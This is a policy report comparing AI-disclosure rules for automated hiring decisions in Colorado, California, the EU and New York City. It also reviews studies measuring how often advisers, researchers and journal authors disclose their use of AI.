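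A recruiter can meet these conditions and still have been influenced. If she sees a score of 40 and then spends ten minutes reading the CV, she may spend them looking for weaknesses. Her employer can prove the ten minutes, her expertise and her authority, but not that she would have reached the same view without seeing the score. The strongest evidence would be a decision she recorded before the software showed her anything, which Standard 1 had listed.

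### xAI's lawsuit and the delay in enforcement

Rejected applicants may not be able to rely on the act in January. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in April 2026 to challenge Colorado's 2024 law. The legislature replaced that law a few weeks later, but the lawsuit continued. Staney reports that in early December a court order still prevented enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

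The order delays enforcement, but the act still takes effect on 1 January. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and individuals get no new right to sue. During the delay, an applicant who receives no notice therefore has little recourse under the act. The attorney general had told businesses that early enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw wanted a firmer promise, such as a 12-month grace period, because a policy statement doesn't bind later decisions.

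### California gives more information to fewer people

California's rules on ADMT also start to apply on 1 January 2027. They cover a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or makes more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's act has no similar size threshold and also applies to non-profits.

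The main difference is how large a role the software must play in the decision. In California, it must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan lists three conditions for human involvement: the person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If all three are met, the software isn't automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and the business doesn't have to give any of the ADMT notices.

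In California, an AI output can heavily influence a decision without creating any duty to disclose it. A recruiter who understands an AI ranking, reads the CVs and can overrule the ranking counts as human involvement, even if she always follows it. Colorado would presume that the ranking influenced her decision, and her employer would have to rebut that presumption. Many employers will probably believe that they meet California's conditions, but the ICO's evidence from Britain suggests that some will be wrong. New York City's hiring law also leaves employers to judge how much their software contributes.

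When California's rules do apply, the notice before use is much fuller than Colorado's. It must reach the applicant at or before the point when the business collects the information it will process. It must explain:

- which categories of personal information affect the output
- what kind of output the software produces and how the business uses it
- whether the output is the only factor, and what part a person plays
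- what happens instead if she opts out
- how to opt out and how to get access to information about the ADMT

An applicant who learns in time that software looks for stated years of experience, for example, can add hers to her application. In Colorado, she would learn this only after a rejection, when it can help her contest the decision but not avoid it.

California gives people the right to access the specific output and to get an explanation of how the business used it. In many fields, the business must also let people either opt out of automated decision-making technology or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, an employer doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the software only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant could therefore receive a full explanation of the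 software without being able to refuse its use.

### The EU's SCHUFA ruling on scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as one example. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent or the decision is necessary for a contract.

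In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled out one way of using the word "solely" to avoid Article 22. The word suggests that any human involvement would take a decision outside the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details and weightings secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA itself made none.

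The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The national court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender usually can't explain a score it didn't calculate, and the agency could have refused to explain it by saying that the lender made the decision.

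The Court gave no percentage or checklist for "draws strongly", but the finding about refusals suggests a practical way to measure it across many decisions. If an employer's recruiters reject 98% of the applicants whom the software ranks low, that is evidence of strong reliance, even if each recruiter could have decided otherwise. However, good recruiters and good software would also agree often, so this measure has the same weakness as Colorado's original presumption. It would help to compare the rate with decisions that recruiters made before seeing the ranking.

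The ruling fits hiring best when a separate company scores the applicants and sends its scores to the employer. When the employer runs the software itself, whether the decision is solely automated depends on how meaningful the recruiter's part in it is. European data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement isn't enough. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. California's three conditions are similar.

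### What an EU explanation must contain

When Article 22 applies, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know why, and Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy.

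The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would qualify. The Court suggested that it could be enough to show how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

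For the applicant in 21st place, such an explanation might read: "If our records had shown a forklift licence, your score would have been 79 instead of 73, and you would have ranked 12th." She would learn more from this than from the formula, because she can check whether the licence was the problem. But the employer has to test the statement before sending it. If the software's scores vary by three points between runs, a change that seems to lift her from 21st to 19th may be only noise.

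A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides by weighing the company's interests against the person's right to know. Colorado's August draft gave the employer more discretion, allowing it to withhold a trade secret as long as it told the applicant it had done so.

Where the contract or consent exception allows an automated decision, Article 22 gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. She can't use these rights effectively without knowing what the decision relied on, and an explanation under this ruling gives her that information.

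### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when a decision isn't solely automated. It treats software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. When such systems "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people, Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell those people that the systems are being used on them. An employer that uses one to rank 200 applicants would therefore have to inform all of them, including those it invites to an interview.

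The Act has an exception for systems that don't pose a significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence decisions. These include tools that do a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a later assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to predict their performance at work. Software that ranks candidates by how well they would do the job usually profiles them, but a tool that only sorts CVs by file type does not.

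Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation after a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This could help a job applicant whose recruiter relied on an AI ranking but was involved enough that the decision fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions.

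Both duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the requirements for this group of high-risk systems, including Article 26(11), until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its date has not formally changed. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. If an applicant requests an explanation before December 2027, the employer will probably argue that the right doesn't exist yet.

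### One rejection under three sets of rules

The vacancy with 200 applicants shows how these tests differ. Suppose the software recommends ten people for interview and the recruiter invites only those ten. She might have copied the names without opening a CV. Or she might have read all 200 CVs over two days, written down ten names with her reasons, and only then opened the ranking and found the same ten. The applicant ranked 21st gets the same rejection email in both cases.

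The table assumes that the employer is large enough for California's rules and that the rejection counts as a hiring decision in each place.

| | Recruiter follows the ranking | Recruiter independently reaches the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Notice before use; notice within 30 days; access to data, correction and possibly human review | Notice before use as a precaution; no later notice if the employer can rebut the presumption |
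| California | Full notice before use; access to the output and how the employer used it; probably no opt-out or appeal | No ADMT notice, because a person was involved |
| EU, under the GDPR | Notice of automated decision-making; an explanation; human intervention, if the decision was lawful at all | No explanation of the logic under Article 22, but she can request her personal data, normally including the score |
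| EU, under the AI Act from 2 December 2027 | Notice that the employer used the system; an explanation on request | The same notice; probably no right to an explanation |

When the recruiter copies the list, all three places require disclosure. In the EU, the employer would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to decide this way at all. The employer can't easily argue that it was necessary to reject people without reading their CVs when a recruiter could have read 200 in two days.

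Colorado requires employers to give notice before using the software, when nobody yet knows whether the recruiter will follow it or decide independently. An employer that intends to show its recruiters a ranking would therefore be wise to notify everyone. If a recruiter then decides independently, her dated notes should rebut the presumption. The presumption wouldn't arise at all if she opened the ranking only after the decision was final, because nobody would have reviewed the output before or during the decision.

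The AI Act's notice is the only one in the table that stays the same in both versions, because it doesn't depend on how the recruiter used the ranking. That makes it easier for an employer to apply and harder to avoid. It also gives the applicant the least information, since she can't tell whether the ranking decided the outcome or only matched the recruiter's own judgment.

Recruiters will often do something in between, such as reading the software's top 20 CVs carefully and never opening the other 180. A recruiter who does this can show independent judgment about the 20, but not about the 180 the software removed before anyone assessed them. In California, she may have provided human involvement for the 20 but not for the 180. In the EU, the 180 rejections look solely automated. In Colorado, the employer would have to show that someone independently reviewed each rejected applicant's information,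 but nobody read their CVs. An employer that asks only whether a recruiter took part in filling the vacancy would give all 200 applicants the same answer, which would be wrong for most of them.

The order of events also matters more than some of these tests reflect. Suppose the recruiter opens the ranking first, then reads all 200 CVs and chooses the same ten people. She meets California's three conditions and has most of the evidence that Colorado asks for, but neither she nor her employer can tell an applicant whether the ranking influenced her choice.

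## Do people and organisations disclose when they are asked to?

Nearly every disclosure rule relies on people to report their own AI use. Measured disclosure rates range from under 1% of astronomy papers to 64% of submissions to a machine-learning conference. The rates differ partly because some publication venues ask about AI more directly than others, and partly because researchers count the answers differently.

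### What investment advisers tell their clients

Investment advisers registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally have to file a brochure describing their services, conflicts of interest and main risks. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *AI use and risk disclosure by investment advisers*, drew a random sample of 400 firms and obtained readable brochures for 388. They used the language model GPT-4o to check these for five kinds of statement, including AI use, AI risk and explicit non-use. GPT-4o classified 23.7% of the brochures as disclosing AI use and 27.6% as mentioning AI as a risk.

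| | Mentions AI risk | No mention of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses AI use | 77 | 15 |
| Discloses no AI use | 30 | 266 |

A client who reads one of the 30 brochures with only a risk warning learns that AI could cause harm, but not whether the adviser uses it.

Chincholikar and Chawla warn that these figures depend on how one counts. The same brochures support estimates from 9.9% to 31.7%:

| What counts | Which advisers | Share |
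|---|---|---|
| The exact phrase "artificial intelligence" | Those serving individuals, weighted to match the real mix of firm sizes | 9.9% |
| Any disclosed use | The same | 13.1% |
| Any disclosed use | All 388 | 23.7% |
| Any mention, including risks and statements of non-use | All 388 | 31.7% |

A competing count by the technology company Astraeus found that only 6% of 6,384 independent wealth advisers disclosed using AI in March 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *AI adoption at US wealth firms lifts productivity without cutting jobs*.

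GPT-4o also made mistakes. When people checked a sample, they confirmed 76% of the brochures it had marked as disclosing AI use, and it had marked 81% of the brochures they identified as disclosing it. If these rates hold for all the brochures, GPT-4o was right about roughly 70 of the 92 it marked, and about 86 brochures (22%) disclose AI use. But the people checking saw only passages selected by a keyword search, so they could not catch disclosures the search had missed.

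In a survey by the brokerage Charles Schwab, 63% of advisers were using or piloting AI. The gap between that figure and 23.7% doesn't show how many advisers are hiding their use of AI, because the survey covered different firms at a different time, and a firm that uses AI to tidy its emails may have no duty to mention it in a brochure. InvestmentNews' *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* describes another survey, in which 80% of firms used AI tools but 70% allowed only internal uses, such as summarising research. Measuring concealment would require knowing what each firm in the sample does with AI.

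Disclosure rose with firm size, from 10.4% of firms in the smallest quarter to 43.8% in the largest. Larger firms may use more AI, or have more compliance staff to write about it. Chawla told Green (2026), in *What 388 Form ADV brochures reveal about how RIAs disclose AI*, that there is no statistical proof that small advisers are using AI without reporting it.

### What computer scientists disclose and what their colleagues expect

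Academic conferences ask for disclosure more directly. Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure policies in 2026. It also compared what researchers think authors should disclose with what authors do disclose.

In the first part, 109 computer scientists rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always necessary). Creating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54. Translating a paper scored 3.31, writing or editing code 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Editing for readability also scored below 2.5.

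Survey respondents rated each task three times, because the need to disclose AI involvement depends on who leads the work. Compared with a version that didn't mention human involvement, ratings were an average of 0.49 points higher when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and 0.44 points lower when the author led and checked the output closely. Respondents disagreed widely, and because they had volunteered for a survey about disclosure, they probably cared about it more than most people.

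In the second part, Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted 13,867 disclosure statements from papers at two conferences. Of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 64% included a statement, compared with 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let them use a checklist or the main text. That may explain some of the gap, but the conferences also attract different authors, and the ICLR figure includes papers that were not accepted.

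| AI use mentioned in the statement | ICLR | EMNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the paper | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Writing or editing code | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Creating synthetic data | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating the paper | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Authors mostly disclose using AI for editing, the use their colleagues consider least important to disclose. This may be because far more of them use AI for editing than for creating data, so it doesn't show that they hide other uses. Their statements also lack details that readers want. In the survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements.

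### Declared and detected AI use in journals

To find out how much AI use goes undeclared, researchers need evidence other than authors' declarations. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) counted 38 words that language models favour, such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal", in 207,111 papers. They used papers from before 2020 to measure how often these words appear in unaided writing, and 392 papers with declared AI help to measure how often they appear in assisted writing.

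Suppose the words are twice as common across all papers as they would be without AI, and three times as common in AI-assisted papers. Then half the papers must be AI-assisted, because half at three times the normal rate and half at the normal rate average out to twice that rate.

With a more elaborate version of this method, Saad and Ting estimate that 54% of 2025 papers show traces of AI, while 0.81% declare its use. By the first half of 2026, the estimated share with traces had reached 87%.

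The hardest part of the estimate is knowing how often people would use "pivotal" today if language models had never existed. Other assumptions about this raise the 2025 estimate to as much as 80%, and it stays at or above 36% in every variant that Saad and Ting tried. Even the lowest figure is more than 40 times the declared share. But a trace of AI may mean only that it corrected the grammar in one section, which many journals allow, so the gap does not measure how many authors broke a rule.

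#### How reliable is detection?

Detection works better for groups of papers than for a single paper. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a commercial detector on manuscripts submitted to ten cancer journals. It flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) from before ChatGPT and 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) from 2024. If the false-positive rate has stayed the same, about 26 of the 2024 abstracts were flagged by mistake. The detector could not distinguish between text that AI had written, translated or edited. These journals require authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did so, according to the *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

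Detectors can also miss a great deal. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles by March 2025, but only 40% of those whose authors declared AI use. If it catches 40% of all assisted articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true share would be about 26%:

(11.2 − 1) / (40 − 1) = 0.26

Text detectors are least useful when AI contributed something other than prose. In *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, a detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, because most of those authors had used it on data or code. Of all the papers it flagged, about one in eight disclosed any AI use. A detector would be no more likely to flag a recruiter's note about a shortlist if software chose the shortlist but she wrote the note herself.

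Signs of AI use in prose are also becoming less common. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used words typical of AI writing at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 and 1.5 times the normal rate in 2026.

Surveys don't rely on detecting AI use, but people may not admit to breaking a rule. A *Nature* survey cited in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* asked researchers whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had, and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to.

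#### Asking in the right place

People seem to disclose AI use more often when the request is prominent. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found declarations of AI use in 7.0% of the 2025 articles it sampled from the publisher Elsevier, which asks for a separate statement on AI. The rate was 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at IEEE and Wiley, and zero at two chemistry publishers. Engineers who publish with Elsevier probably don't use AI several times as often as other engineers, so these rates mostly reflect what each publisher requests.

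Unclear rules are another reason people don't disclose AI use. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses a report that 90% of certain orthopaedic articles contained AI text, while 1% disclosed it. The paper attributes the gap partly to possible false positives in AI detection and partly to inconsistent guidance, which leaves authors unsure what to declare.

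### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of those employers had no relevant vacancies. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted audits and 12 (4%) had posted notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

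Those numbers don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that weights a software score at 40% and two interviews at 30% each is covered, but wouldn't be if it changed the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether an employer with no notice has broken the law, uses software that falls outside it, or uses none. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. A missing notice on a website is also weak evidence because employers may send notices to applicants by email or post.

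Employers' discretion may also have skewed the published audits towards favourable results. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so if software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Regulators often treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, or not to publish.

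The state's Comptroller later examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the software where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

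### When silence pays

A simple model shows why someone might keep quiet. Let d be the cost of disclosing AI use, such as lost trust and business. Let e be the cost of being exposed after hiding it, and p the probability of exposure. Silence is cheaper when:

p × e < d

Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that being exposed for using AI is more damaging than disclosing it, because trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use. But if exposure is twice as damaging as disclosure, staying silent is still less damaging on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%.

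In this example with invented figures, an agency handles the vacancy with 200 applicants for an employer and uses software to choose the shortlist. The agency expects to lose £2,000 in future work if it tells the employer. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the employer finds out some other way, and the agency would then lose the account and have to refund its fee, at a cost of £20,000. The expected cost of silence is therefore £1,000, which is £1,000 less than the cost of disclosure. Disclosure becomes cheaper only if the chance of exposure rises above 10%.

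| Situation | d | p | e | p × e | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | £2,000 | 5% | £20,000 | £1,000 | Silence |
| Thorough audits | £2,000 | 12.6% | £20,000 | £2,520 | Disclosure |
| Superficial audits | £2,000 | 5.6% | £20,000 | about £1,110 | Silence |
| £30,000 fine for hiding AI use | £2,000 | 5% | £50,000 | £2,500 | Disclosure |
| Universal duty to disclose | £1,200 | 8% | £20,000 | £1,600 | Disclosure |
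| Safe harbour | £800 | 5% | £20,000 | £1,000 | Disclosure |

Audits raise p. In the second row, an auditor checks one job in ten and detects hidden AI use in 80% of those it checks. In the third row, it checks just as many but detects only 6%, about the share of potential problems that New York's department found, and the agency's best choice is the same as with no audits.

Fines raise e. Colorado's 60-day period for correcting violations lowers it, because a company that gets caught may be able to fix the problem without paying anything.

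A universal duty to disclose works mainly by lowering d, since an employer can't easily avoid AI by switching agencies if most others disclose it too. It can also raise p. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) argues that journals should require authors to declare every use of AI that affected the final text, including copy-editing, partly because a missing declaration would then stand out. In the table, disclosure becomes cheaper only when both changes happen together. The effect on d would be smaller if many agencies used no AI or ignored the duty, because the employer could still choose one of them.

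A safe harbour protects people who disclose from some of the legal consequences. The last row assumes that £1,200 of the original £2,000 came from claims that the disclosure itself might prompt. Employers in New York face this risk, because a published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered employers protection for publishing an audit. Full protection would leave applicants worse off if it also shielded biased software. A narrower version could protect an employer only while it corrects a problem it has disclosed.

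The agency could also stop using the software. If the software saves it £1,500 per vacancy, using it secretly is worthwhile without any intervention, because the expected cost of silence is only £1,000. With thorough audits, the cheapest way to keep using it costs £2,000, so the agency would go back to reading CVs. Some employers in New York similarly avoided such tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether applicants gain depends on how the recruiters compare with the software they replace.

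Saad and Ting think journals should concentrate on removing the stigma of disclosure. They argue that this would cost nothing, whereas enforcement can't succeed because the evidence of AI use is disappearing. They are probably right that AI use will become harder to detect in edited prose. But journals can't remove the stigma just by announcing a change, and Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when disclosure was compulsory and when people already knew about the AI.

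The stigma also seems to grow with the AI's role. The AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* all penalised papers for disclosing that AI had done all the work, but not for disclosing AI assistance. A hypothesis or shortlist suggested by AI also leaves less trace than an edited paragraph. People who use AI to reach a judgment may therefore face a higher d and a lower p than people who use it for grammar. They would then have more reason to stay silent, even though their disclosure matters most.

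People often don't calculate whether to disclose, although the model assumes they do. Some disclose because they think they should, and others stay silent because they misread the policy or forgot that they had used AI. A clear question on a form might help with misunderstandings, which audits and fines will do little to prevent.

### Boilerplate and exaggeration

A firm can also disclose AI use in words that reveal nothing. Suppose 60 of 100 agencies use AI, and all 100 print "We may use AI in our services" at the bottom of their contracts. An employer who reads this still has a 60% chance of dealing with an agency that uses AI, the same as if every agency had stayed silent. Each agency loses almost no trust, because its competitors print the sentence too, and it gains a defence if the employer later complains, so both d and e fall.

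According to InvestmentNews' *Using AI carries specific risks for financial advice firms, warns Merrill*, the wealth manager Merrill added AI to a brochure section on technology risks, which it describes as shared with "all companies". A general risk warning like this may be accurate, but a client can't tell from it whether AI had any part in the advice about her pension.

Even a detailed statement can be boilerplate. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one that appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. Shared authors could not explain the repetition. In the statement, the authors say they used AI to polish the language, deny that it had any role in the ideas or analysis, and accept full responsibility. The statement contains everything survey respondents wanted, and an AI detector flagged it as AI-generated. It could be true of all 95 papers, but a reader has little reason to think the authors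 wrote it to describe their own work.

Some firms exaggerate their use of AI because it attracts customers. For them d is negative, so the model predicts too much disclosure instead of too little. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers over such exaggeration, now called "AI-washing". Delphia had claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to make predictions, but the SEC found that it had never developed the capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised forecasts that it could not substantiate. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

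Chincholikar and Chawla searched their 388 brochures for similar claims. Five contained language close enough to check, and none of these made an unsupported promotional claim. That suggests such wording is rare in brochures, but it doesn't show how many firms exaggerate, because a false claim in plain language looks the same as a true one.

An examiner has to look at a firm's software as well as its brochure to catch exaggerated claims about AI, and could also find AI use that the firm left out. In the InvestmentNews survey, 86% of firms kept an inventory of approved AI tools, which an examiner could use as a starting point. But the inventory doesn't show which tools the firm used for a particular client, and it won't include a chatbot that an employee opened on her own phone.
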